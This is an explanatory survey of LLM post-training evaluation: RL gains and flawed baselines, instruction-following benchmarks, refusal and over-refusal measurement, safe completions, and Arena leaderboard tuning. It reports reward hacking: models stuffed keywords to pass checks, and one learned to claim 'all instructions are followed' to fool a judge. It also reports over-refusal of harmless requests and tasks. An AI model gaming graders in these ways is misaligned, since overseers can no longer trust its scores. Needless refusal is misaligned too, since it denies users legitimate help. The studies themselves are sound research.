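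These models are tiny and the tasks are artificial, and real problems rarely divide into two known steps. Still, the repeated ASAP runs on software tasks showed that full-solution support can be measured on realistic work. Mid-training data is one way to raise it.

### Gains that came from bad baselines

A low score for the starting model can make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. NVIDIA's prolonged training raised scores on logic puzzles by 54.8 points, by far the largest gain in any subject. But the starting model put its answers in a mathematical box instead of the requested answer tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. Liu and colleagues noticed this and concluded that formatting is fairly easy to learn. An unknown part of the 54.8-point gain therefore came from better instruction adherence.

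In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and compared the scores reported for the models before training with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported scores that were substantially too low because of the wrong answer format, poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling settings or a lack of examples in the prompt. In several cases, the starting model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained model.

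The most surprising of the seven was Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer, and measured these gains on MATH-500 (another spelling of MATH500):

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards were random) | 21.4 |
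| The right format | 13.8 |

The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning by writing code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. They argue that GRPO strengthens common habits even when rewards are random, because it limits how far a token's probability can rise in one update, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while the limit for a token at 90% would be 108%, so it has no effect. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias when there were only two possible actions, both equally good. GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting model was more likely to choose, while a standard older algorithm did not.

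*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports evidence for another cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had very probably seen the MATH-500 test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. The review describes the cause as unsettled, partly because gains appeared in other experiments on models outside the Qwen family.

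Part of the gain from random rewards may have needed no training. In *Spurious Rewards*, the Qwen model started at about 49%, whereas Chandak and colleagues cite a standardised score of about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gain would be 6 or 7 points. That comparison could be unfair, because better settings might have raised the trained model's score too. But a later paper by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. This strongly suggests that much of the gain from random rewards came from bringing out ability the model already had.

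Small tests add noise to these comparisons. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. AIME24 was among the noisiest tests because each problem is worth 3.3 points. Under standard conditions, reinforcement learning gave models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 little or no significant improvement. Qwen2.5-Math base models did improve, so bad baselines and noise don't explain every gain.

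### What each side has established

Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the public training methods of early 2025 mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and that long training could make some problems unreachable. Their base models received no solved examples and often formatted answers badly. These disadvantages exaggerate the gain from training when models get one attempt, but they make the base models' strong results with many attempts (large k) more convincing. The experiments don't show that reinforcement learning can't add ability under other conditions.

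Yuan et al. and Qu both show such conditions in artificial tasks. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it already knows, so that it often finds solutions it almost never found before. Whether to call this a new ability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed, but in practice a model that needs thousands of attempts per problem can't do the task. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning supplying a step or method the model lacked altogether.

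There is much less evidence about leading commercial models, because outsiders can't sample their base models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the extra problems o1 solved GPT-4o's base model would also have solved in 1,000 attempts.

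## Checking by program whether an answer follows instructions

A program can check some of what users ask about the form of an answer, such as a word limit, a required phrase or a ban on commas, much as it can check mathematical answers to reward correct ones in reinforcement learning. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from such requirements. It leaves out vague requests, such as asking for a funny tone, so scoring an answer doesn't require a judge.

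### How IFEval scores an answer

Each of IFEval's 541 prompts combines a task with one or more requirements, drawn from 25 types. The researchers checked every prompt by hand and varied the wording so that a model couldn't do well just by knowing one phrasing.

In an example adapted from one of the prompts, a user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants fewer than 50 words, no commas and the closing phrase "Any other questions?" The model replies, "John Gamgee built it in London in 1876. Do you want to know more?" The reply is under 50 words and has no commas, but it ends with the wrong phrase. It scores two out of three on *instruction-level accuracy*, the share of requirements met, and zero on *prompt-level accuracy*, the share of prompts for which every requirement is met.

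Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the answer to prompt i meets requirement j, and 0 if it doesn't. With m prompts and nᵢ requirements in prompt i:

prompt-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

instruction-level accuracy = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ nᵢ

A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently, meets all three in only 73% of such prompts.

Both measures have a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the answer as written. If the model had ended with the right phrase in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type would have made it fail. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the answer, with and without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and counts a requirement as met if any version meets it. This keeps an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure. It can also wrongly pass an answer that breaks a word limit, because the answer may meet the limit once the first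 line is removed. In November 2023, GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy was 76.9% strict and 79.3% loose, and its instruction-level accuracy was 83.6% strict and 85.4% loose.

The reply "Thomas Edison built it in Paris in 1920. Any other questions?" would pass all three checks, although it is wrong about the builder, the place and the year. By design, IFEval does not check for such errors, so a high score is not evidence that a model's answers are true or useful.

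### What happened when models trained for the checks

By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Developers can generate as many training examples as they like from its 25 types of instruction, and the Nemotron-4 340B technical report describes doing this.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' skill at following instructions carries over to 58 new types of requirement. Its benchmark, IFBench, attaches these to 300 unpublished messages from real chatbot users. One requirement is to write two statements for every question, and another is to put every Nth word in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench.

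Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval. The drop alone is weak evidence for this, because the new requirements are also harder. For example, keeping a ratio of statements to questions takes more planning than avoiding commas. Their training experiments are more convincing. When they added more of IFEval's own requirement types to the training data, IFEval scores rose but IFBench scores changed much less. Models also did worse on numbers outside the range used in training, such as a limit of 10 sentences after training on limits of 20 to 40.

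Some of the skill transfers to requirements not used in training. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on five broad kinds of requirement improved performance in most IFEval categories, including some that the training had not covered.

Pyatkin and colleagues then used the checks as the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives scores in per cent. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares two answers, and GSM8K is the set of school word problems.

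| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after preference optimisation | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| The same model after training on the checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model after training on the checks | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

Tülu became much better at meeting requirements and stayed about as good at arithmetic, but its score from the judge fell by 12 points. The Qwen model beat most leading models of the time on IFBench, yet its answers almost never won a comparison. Its GSM8K score probably understates its arithmetic ability, because it had no other post-training and the earlier prompt comparisons showed how badly base models can do in an unsuitable format.

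A model can satisfy the checks and ignore the user's question, as one published answer shows. The prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with instructions to include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned the flower shop.

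To discourage such answers, the researchers added a second reward from a model trained on human preferences. An answer that passed a check got a bonus if the preference model also scored it highly and a deduction if it didn't. Tülu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but its IFBench score was 30%. Training with the combined reward therefore kept less than a quarter of the gain on new requirements, at least with these settings.

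### Requirements that need a judge

No simple program can check whether an answer sounds like Shakespeare or suits a parent working from home. Evaluators usually give these cases to a judge model, and the result depends on the question they ask it.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) started with simple requests and added one constraint at a time, up to five. GPT-4 was given the whole series of requests and asked to identify each added constraint and decide whether the answer met it. On 100 sampled cases, its verdicts agreed with the majority view of three human experts 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. When GPT-4 instead rated the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counted as a pass, its agreement with the expert majority fell to 67%.

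With only 100 cases, the gap between 88% and 85% could easily be chance, but the gap between 88% and 67% is too large to be. Some of the larger gap may come from the cut-off of 5, since a stricter one might have matched the experts better. Showing the series of requests also helped, since agreement was 79% without it. Still, how good an answer is often differs from how well it follows instructions, and the two measures also ranked models differently. WizardLM-13B beat GPT-3.5 on overall quality, 89.2 to 86.3, but met an average of 2.2 consecutive levels of constraints against GPT-3.5's 2.9.

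FollowBench also shows why both ways of counting are useful. On requests with five constraints, GPT-4 met 72.3% of the constraints and met all five in 61.9% of requests. If its failures had been independent, it would have met all five about 20% of the time. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain requests, which an average over single constraints would not show.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to long conversations. Human experts wrote 1,645 prompts for the benchmark, each with a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no questions. A judge model, o3-mini, answers each question. For a request about hiking trails, for example, it checks whether the answer lists five to eight hikes, orders them by duration and replaces two trails from the previous turn. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

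GPT-5 had the highest score in November 2025, at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 68.4%. These scores predate the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5 did best on single requests (86.9%) and worse when it had to remember instructions from earlier in a conversation (73.9%) or follow the developer's standing instructions in a system prompt (72.8%). The scores understate how often models comply in ordinary use, because the experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed.

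The judge is a weak point, with an F1 score of 0.72 against human verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its errors matter more under all-or-nothing scoring because one wrong verdict can change the result. A judge that is right about each criterion 95% of the time would get all eight criteria in a rubric right only 66% of the time. A three-point lead, such as GPT-5's over Gemini 3 Pro, is therefore not very secure.

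He and colleagues also used rubrics as a reward to train Llama 4 Maverick. Its score rose from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF but only from 89.9% to 90.0% on IFEval, so IFEval alone would have shown almost none of the improvement. Early on, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers trained a better judge and added a criterion against such remarks to every rubric.

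### Better mathematics and worse adherence

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training that makes a model better at reasoning also improves adherence, or at least doesn't reduce it, as we would expect if adherence were just another result of general ability. It used MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems that each carry one to three checkable requirements. Among 23 reasoning models, the best, Qwen3-14B, met all the requirements on 50.7% of problems. Model size was a poor predictor of adherence, with Qwen3-4B scoring 44.1%, slightly above a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

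The researchers also trained several models on mathematics themselves. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Training | Average mathematics score | Met all requirements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, on worked solutions | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.4 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for using reasoning markers | 24.8 | 14.5 |

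With supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, the mathematics score more than doubled, but adherence fell by half, from 67 problems to 32, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The same training also lowered adherence in three other models, but only by five to nine problems each, so the evidence that it generally lowers adherence is weaker than the paper suggests. The last row also indicates that the loss is avoidable, although that model gained less in mathematics.

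One possible cause is that long reasoning puts a lot of text between the request and the final answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues made a small model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, and it followed instructions less well. When they repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all requirements rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model was able to meet many of the requirements it had missed. However, its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

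On AdvancedIF, by contrast, some models scored higher when they reasoned more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.4% with full reasoning and 60.9% with minimal reasoning, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.8% and 58.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed. The two sets of results are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on what the training rewarded. Fu and colleagues rewarded correct mathematics and, at most, the use of reasoning markers, whereas commercial developers presumably also train their reasoning models to follow instructions. Such models can then use reasoning to check their answers against the request.

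Ordinary instruction tuning can also affect adherence differently from other abilities. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for selecting a small, high-quality subset of training data. Training on the selected data improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full set still gave better IFEval scores. According to the paper, this is because adherence depends more on having enough varied instructions than on the quality of each example.

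### Base models in a dialogue format

All these benchmarks are designed for models that try to answer. Pyatkin and colleagues gave no IFEval scores for base models without further training because these have no chat template. Li and colleagues used their RuDE test on base models to predict assistants' AdvancedIF scores, but left out the system-prompt part of the benchmark for a similar reason.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested base models given only the format of a dialogue, with each request placed between a marker that opens the user's turn and one that opens the assistant's turn. A judge model compared the output with that of the same model after instruction tuning on 1,030 pairs of requests and answers. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Base Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of the comparisons and base OLMo-7B won 4.7%. Typical faults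 included copying pieces of the formatting and refusing harmless requests.

The researchers then removed the requests from the tuning data and trained on the answers alone. This can teach a model what an assistant's answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request. The table shows this and several other changes to Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the base model | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
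|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on chess games only | 2.1% |
| Training on poems only | 22.9% |
| Training on school mathematics only | 23.7% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |
| Training on answers without requests | 43.3% |

A model trained only on poems answered ordinary questions in ordinary prose. The three rules adjust the probabilities of the next token as the model writes. They gradually raise the chance of stopping, penalise repetition, and raise or lower 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

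Hewitt and colleagues infer that base models already connect requests with suitable answers but give too little probability to answers in the style of an assistant. They found that the Llama-2-7B base model gave the answer written for a request a higher probability than an answer to a different request 80% of the time, compared with 77% after instruction tuning. This test is fairly easy, since matching the topic would often be enough. A stronger objection is that pretraining may have included instruction data. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, however, and the model still won 43.7% of comparisons after training on answers alone. The objection applies more to recent base models that have had mid-training on instructions.

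### How thin the layer is

These findings support the common view that a model needs to learn little beyond pretraining to follow instructions. But Hewitt and colleagues measured instruction following with a judge of overall quality, which FollowBench showed to be a poor measure of whether answers meet their constraints. Their result is more about whether a model answers a request at all than about adherence as IFEval defines it.

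In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained models on answers alone, and human raters found most of the models' answers acceptable. But when the researchers broke requests into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after this training and 77% after normal instruction tuning. Gemma-2-9B met 74% and 79%, respectively. One request was for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The model trained only on answers wrote sensible questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

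The thin-layer view is convincing for the switch from continuing a text to answering a request, since three rules can partly produce that switch without any training. It is less convincing for exact requirements. After Tülu had been through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, training on the checks raised its IFBench score by another 19 points, but it still failed more than half the prompts.

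Even that extra training took only about a day on eight processors, far less than pretraining, and it worked almost as well without earlier instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-7B reached 87.8% on IFEval when Pyatkin and colleagues started from the base model and 89.1% when they started from the instruction-tuned version. Pretraining therefore seems to supply most of what a model needs to meet checkable requirements, but the model meets them reliably only after training that rewards it for doing so. The MathIF results suggest that later training for other goals can undo part of this improvement, so a developer who measures adherence only once, after instruction tuning, may overestimate it in the final model.

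## Refusals in base models and in assistants

A model that followed every instruction would also follow harmful ones, so developers train assistants to decline some requests. Researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in this training, since a base model just predicts text. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by giving base models harmful requests.

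### Refusing before post-training

The researchers used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Each had a matching assistant, which for LLaMA was Vicuna. They formatted every prompt as a dialogue, but the details differed by model. Base Qwen handled its assistant's chat template. Base Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until they slightly changed the turn markers. For LLaMA, they used only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT", because Vicuna's usual system prompt describes a helpful, polite assistant and could have hinted at the expected behaviour. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

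On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the assistants refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. So post-training made refusals of harmful requests much more common, but it didn't introduce them.

Qwen and Gemma were trained after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web. The test included LLaMA 1 because all of its web text predates ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Transcripts may therefore explain why newer base models refuse in the style of an assistant, but not why base models refuse at all.

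The prompt also strongly affects refusal rates. In a follow-up check posted under the article, Pythia 12B, another base model with older training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when prompted with plain dialogue labels. With Vicuna's system prompt, it refused all of them, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. One reader suggested that a base model would predict a "henchman" to be far less scrupulous than an "assistant". Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact rates.

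Newer base models also refuse. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave Olmo-3-7B-Base 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. When the prompts used plain dialogue labels, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. A judge model labelled 27.3% of the responses to unsafe requests as harmful, though that label also covers responses that only begin to comply or just repeat the request. About 16% were neither refusals nor labelled harmful.

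Olmo's developers included instructions in its mid-training data, and some developers now put refusals into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text cut the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in one variant. A recent base model's refusal rate may therefore partly reflect its developers' safety policy.

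### Harmful answers, needless refusals and inability

A high refusal rate on harmful requests can come from good judgement, from refusing nearly everything or from being unable to answer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports a clear case of inability. Before any Hausa safety training, a model "refused" all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. But a judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests. It mostly couldn't write usable Hausa. Harmless requests in the same language expose this problem. A helpful-only version of the model, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse, can also expose it.

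Evaluators test whether models refuse too much by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the examples "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Kim and Kim found that training on refusal statements makes models rely on surface cues such as the word "shoot". Training only on the reasons for refusing reduced needless refusals and kept safety at a similar level.

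XSTest, which Wang and colleagues used, was an early test of this kind. One of its safe questions asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it couldn't help harm "any living being, including a Python process". OR-Bench, a much larger set, collects harmless requests that sound borderline, such as one for help with a website about free speech and debatable content.

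Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight assistants on both sets and two others. They measured over-refusal and *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. These are some of their OR-Bench results.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
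| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused far more harmless requests than Llama and still gave many more harmful answers. Qwen did well on both measures, so a low rate of one error doesn't require a high rate of the other.

Al Hasan and Biswas go further and conclude that the two errors are unrelated, because their correlation across the models was −0.03. That conclusion is too strong, because with 21 models the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.40, and the result depends heavily on Airavata. A rough recalculation on 18 of the other models gives about −0.4, so among those, models that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer harmful answers. The paper's XSTest percentages also look too low. They are all multiples of 1/450, which suggests the researchers divided by all 450 requests instead of the 250 safe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B's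 over-refusal rate would be 7.6%, not 4.2%.

The older over-refusal tests are now too easy for strong models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 requests from ten public sets and gave them to six recent models, which scored close to the maximum on the older tests. Newer tests measure over-refusal in other settings. *AOR-Bench* (2026), for example, gives spoken or recorded material to models that process audio and still finds high over-refusal rates, including 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni.

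### A worked example with 400 requests

Suppose two assistants each receive 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 190 (95%) | 60 (30%) | 2.17 |
| Model Y | 170 (85%) | 10 (5%) | 2.68 |

X refuses more harmful requests, which makes it look safer, but it also refuses six times as many harmless ones, so part of its lead comes from refusing more of everything. The measure d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, shows how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, separately from how readily it refuses.

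Imagine that each request gets a danger score, and that the model refuses whenever the score is above a threshold c. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread but a mean of d′, so a larger d′ means less overlap between the two. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse, then the refusal rates F on harmless requests and H on harmful ones are

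F = 1 − Φ(c), so c = −z(F)

H = 1 − Φ(c − d′), so d′ = z(H) + c = z(H) − z(F)

For X, this gives 1.645 + 0.524 = 2.17, and for Y, 1.036 + 1.645 = 2.68. X's threshold is 0.52 and Y's is 1.64. If X's threshold rose until X refused 5% of harmless requests, as Y does, X would refuse only 70% of the harmful ones, or 140 compared with Y's 170.

This doesn't settle which model to release. The difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.26, so the two models are barely distinguishable even with 400 requests. The measure also treats both errors as equally bad, and X gives only 10 harmful answers while Y gives 30. The choice also depends on the mix of real requests. If 1% are harmful, then for every 10,000 requests X would answer 10 fewer harmful ones than Y but refuse 2,475 more harmless ones. Whether the extra refusals are justified depends on how bad those 10 answers are.

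The formula gives about 1.8 for the base models and 3.2 for the assistants when applied to the averages from Kissane and colleagues. These values are approximate because each combines three models, and searching for stock phrases probably misses some refusals by base models. Still, the assistants refused many more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, so post-training did more than lower the threshold for refusing. The formula also gives about 1.8 for Olmo-3-7B-Base, in a test where the safe requests were chosen to look unsafe.

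### Keywords and judge models

All of these rates depend on how evaluators recognise a refusal. Matching stock phrases is easy and worked fairly well on older assistants. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons, so a list of phrases can miss their refusals. A list can also count an answer as a refusal when it opens with an apology but then does what the user asked.

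A judge model can read the whole answer. Al Hasan and Biswas used two, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, to sort each answer into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly on answers that gave partial help or opened with a warning. The correlation for harmful compliance is probably low partly because most models' rates are near zero, where small differences can change their order.

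A human check of 50 disagreements from XSTest doesn't give a usable error rate for either judge on disputed answers. One of the researchers reportedly agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. If the judges gave different labels in every case, the researcher could agree with only one of them each time, and the two counts couldn't total more than 50. Perhaps the check used broader categories in which the judges often agreed.

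Some evaluators use stricter or finer rules for classifying refusals. The study that pooled ten test sets counted a refusal only when judges from two model families agreed, and it recorded blocks by the provider's safety filters separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge that rates responses from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a shutdown that blocks even safe related requests). Level 2 includes responses that decline the exact request but offer a useful, safe alternative. A yes-or-no judge would have to classify these as either refusals or answers.

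### From refusals to safe completions

Such answers became much more important in August 2025, when OpenAI described a change in how it trains models to handle risky requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem using two requests for the same calculations about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the request that read like a technical problem and flatly refused the one that sounded more sinister. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, though the answer would be equally dangerous in both cases.

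GPT-5 learned to judge its own answer instead. Given the technical version, it withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without values. Training taught it to choose between a full answer, a *safe completion* that stays general, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward was

r = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. To take some invented values, a detailed dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. Refusing is still better than doing harm, but it is no longer the best response if the model can help safely.

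To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the versions' answers to requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but those models differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison is good evidence that the method makes answers more useful without making them less safe. The evidence that it makes them safer is weaker, because the gap was small and a model-graded test found a slightly higher rate of unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity.

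OpenAI's main test scores safety first, then rates the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal gets 1 and a full answer gets 4. Leaving out unsafe answers keeps a model from gaining points for dangerous help, but two models' helpfulness scores can then come from different sets of requests.

Older refusal tests can misclassify safe completions. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models had low refusal rates on 100 unsafe requests because the judge counted pointing users to support services as engaging with the request, even though the answers didn't provide the harmful help. If model Y in the worked example replaced 60 of its 170 refusals of harmful requests with safe general answers, its refusal rate would fall from 85% to 55% and its d′ from 2.68 to 1.77, although it would do no more harm. Conversely, a vague, overcautious answer to a harmless request doesn't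 count as a refusal, even if it fails to help the user.

### Figures from 2026

Developers have changed their measures accordingly. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a *harmless response rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the answer didn't help with the harm. Refusals and safe redirections both count. The card also reports over-refusal on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Both sets of requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives the results from Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1, first without a system prompt and then with the consumer app's system prompt.

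| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmless responses, app | Over-refusal, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

The app's system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47% of harmful requests and raised over-refusal only slightly. A keyword test would have missed many of the harmful answers given without the prompt, because the model refused the explicit request and then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to give a drug dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, and many of the answers marked as harmful discouraged drug use.

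Small differences between these models mean little. Fable 5's harmless response rate in the app was 98.51% in the Opus 5 card and 99.54% in the later one. This change, which Anthropic attributes to routine updates to the evaluation, is larger than most of the gaps in the column.

OpenAI has also moved away from refusal rates. The main measure in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answers and actions are within policy. OpenAI no longer relies mainly on its older standard tests because models had nearly reached the maximum score. The new tests use conversations that earlier models handled badly, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

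Refusal rates are still useful where any help would be harmful. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick models into assisting with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison may favour Astra, because in similar tests in the system card, OpenAI had designed the attacks to succeed against earlier models.

A model can also refuse far more or less often than the product built around it. Both companies' main tests leave out the extra safety filters that run in production. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test without a system prompt, but evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that it refused about 35% of the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and passed the work to an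 older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The two tests used different tasks, but the production filters are the most likely reason for such a large gap. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

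## Human votes, answer style and the Llama 4 entry on the Arena leaderboard

Refusal tests and constraint checks leave out much of what people like or dislike in an answer. To measure preference alignment more broadly, evaluators show people two answers and ask which is better. The best-known source of such votes is Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one or declare a tie. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, under the research group LMSYS, and was later called LMArena. Developers advertise their models' ranks on its leaderboard, so they have a reason to train models to win votes.

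### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena leaderboard score of 1417, which put the model in second place. The announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. Testers soon noticed that Maverick did much worse elsewhere.

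LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often contained emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to tighten its policies and tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

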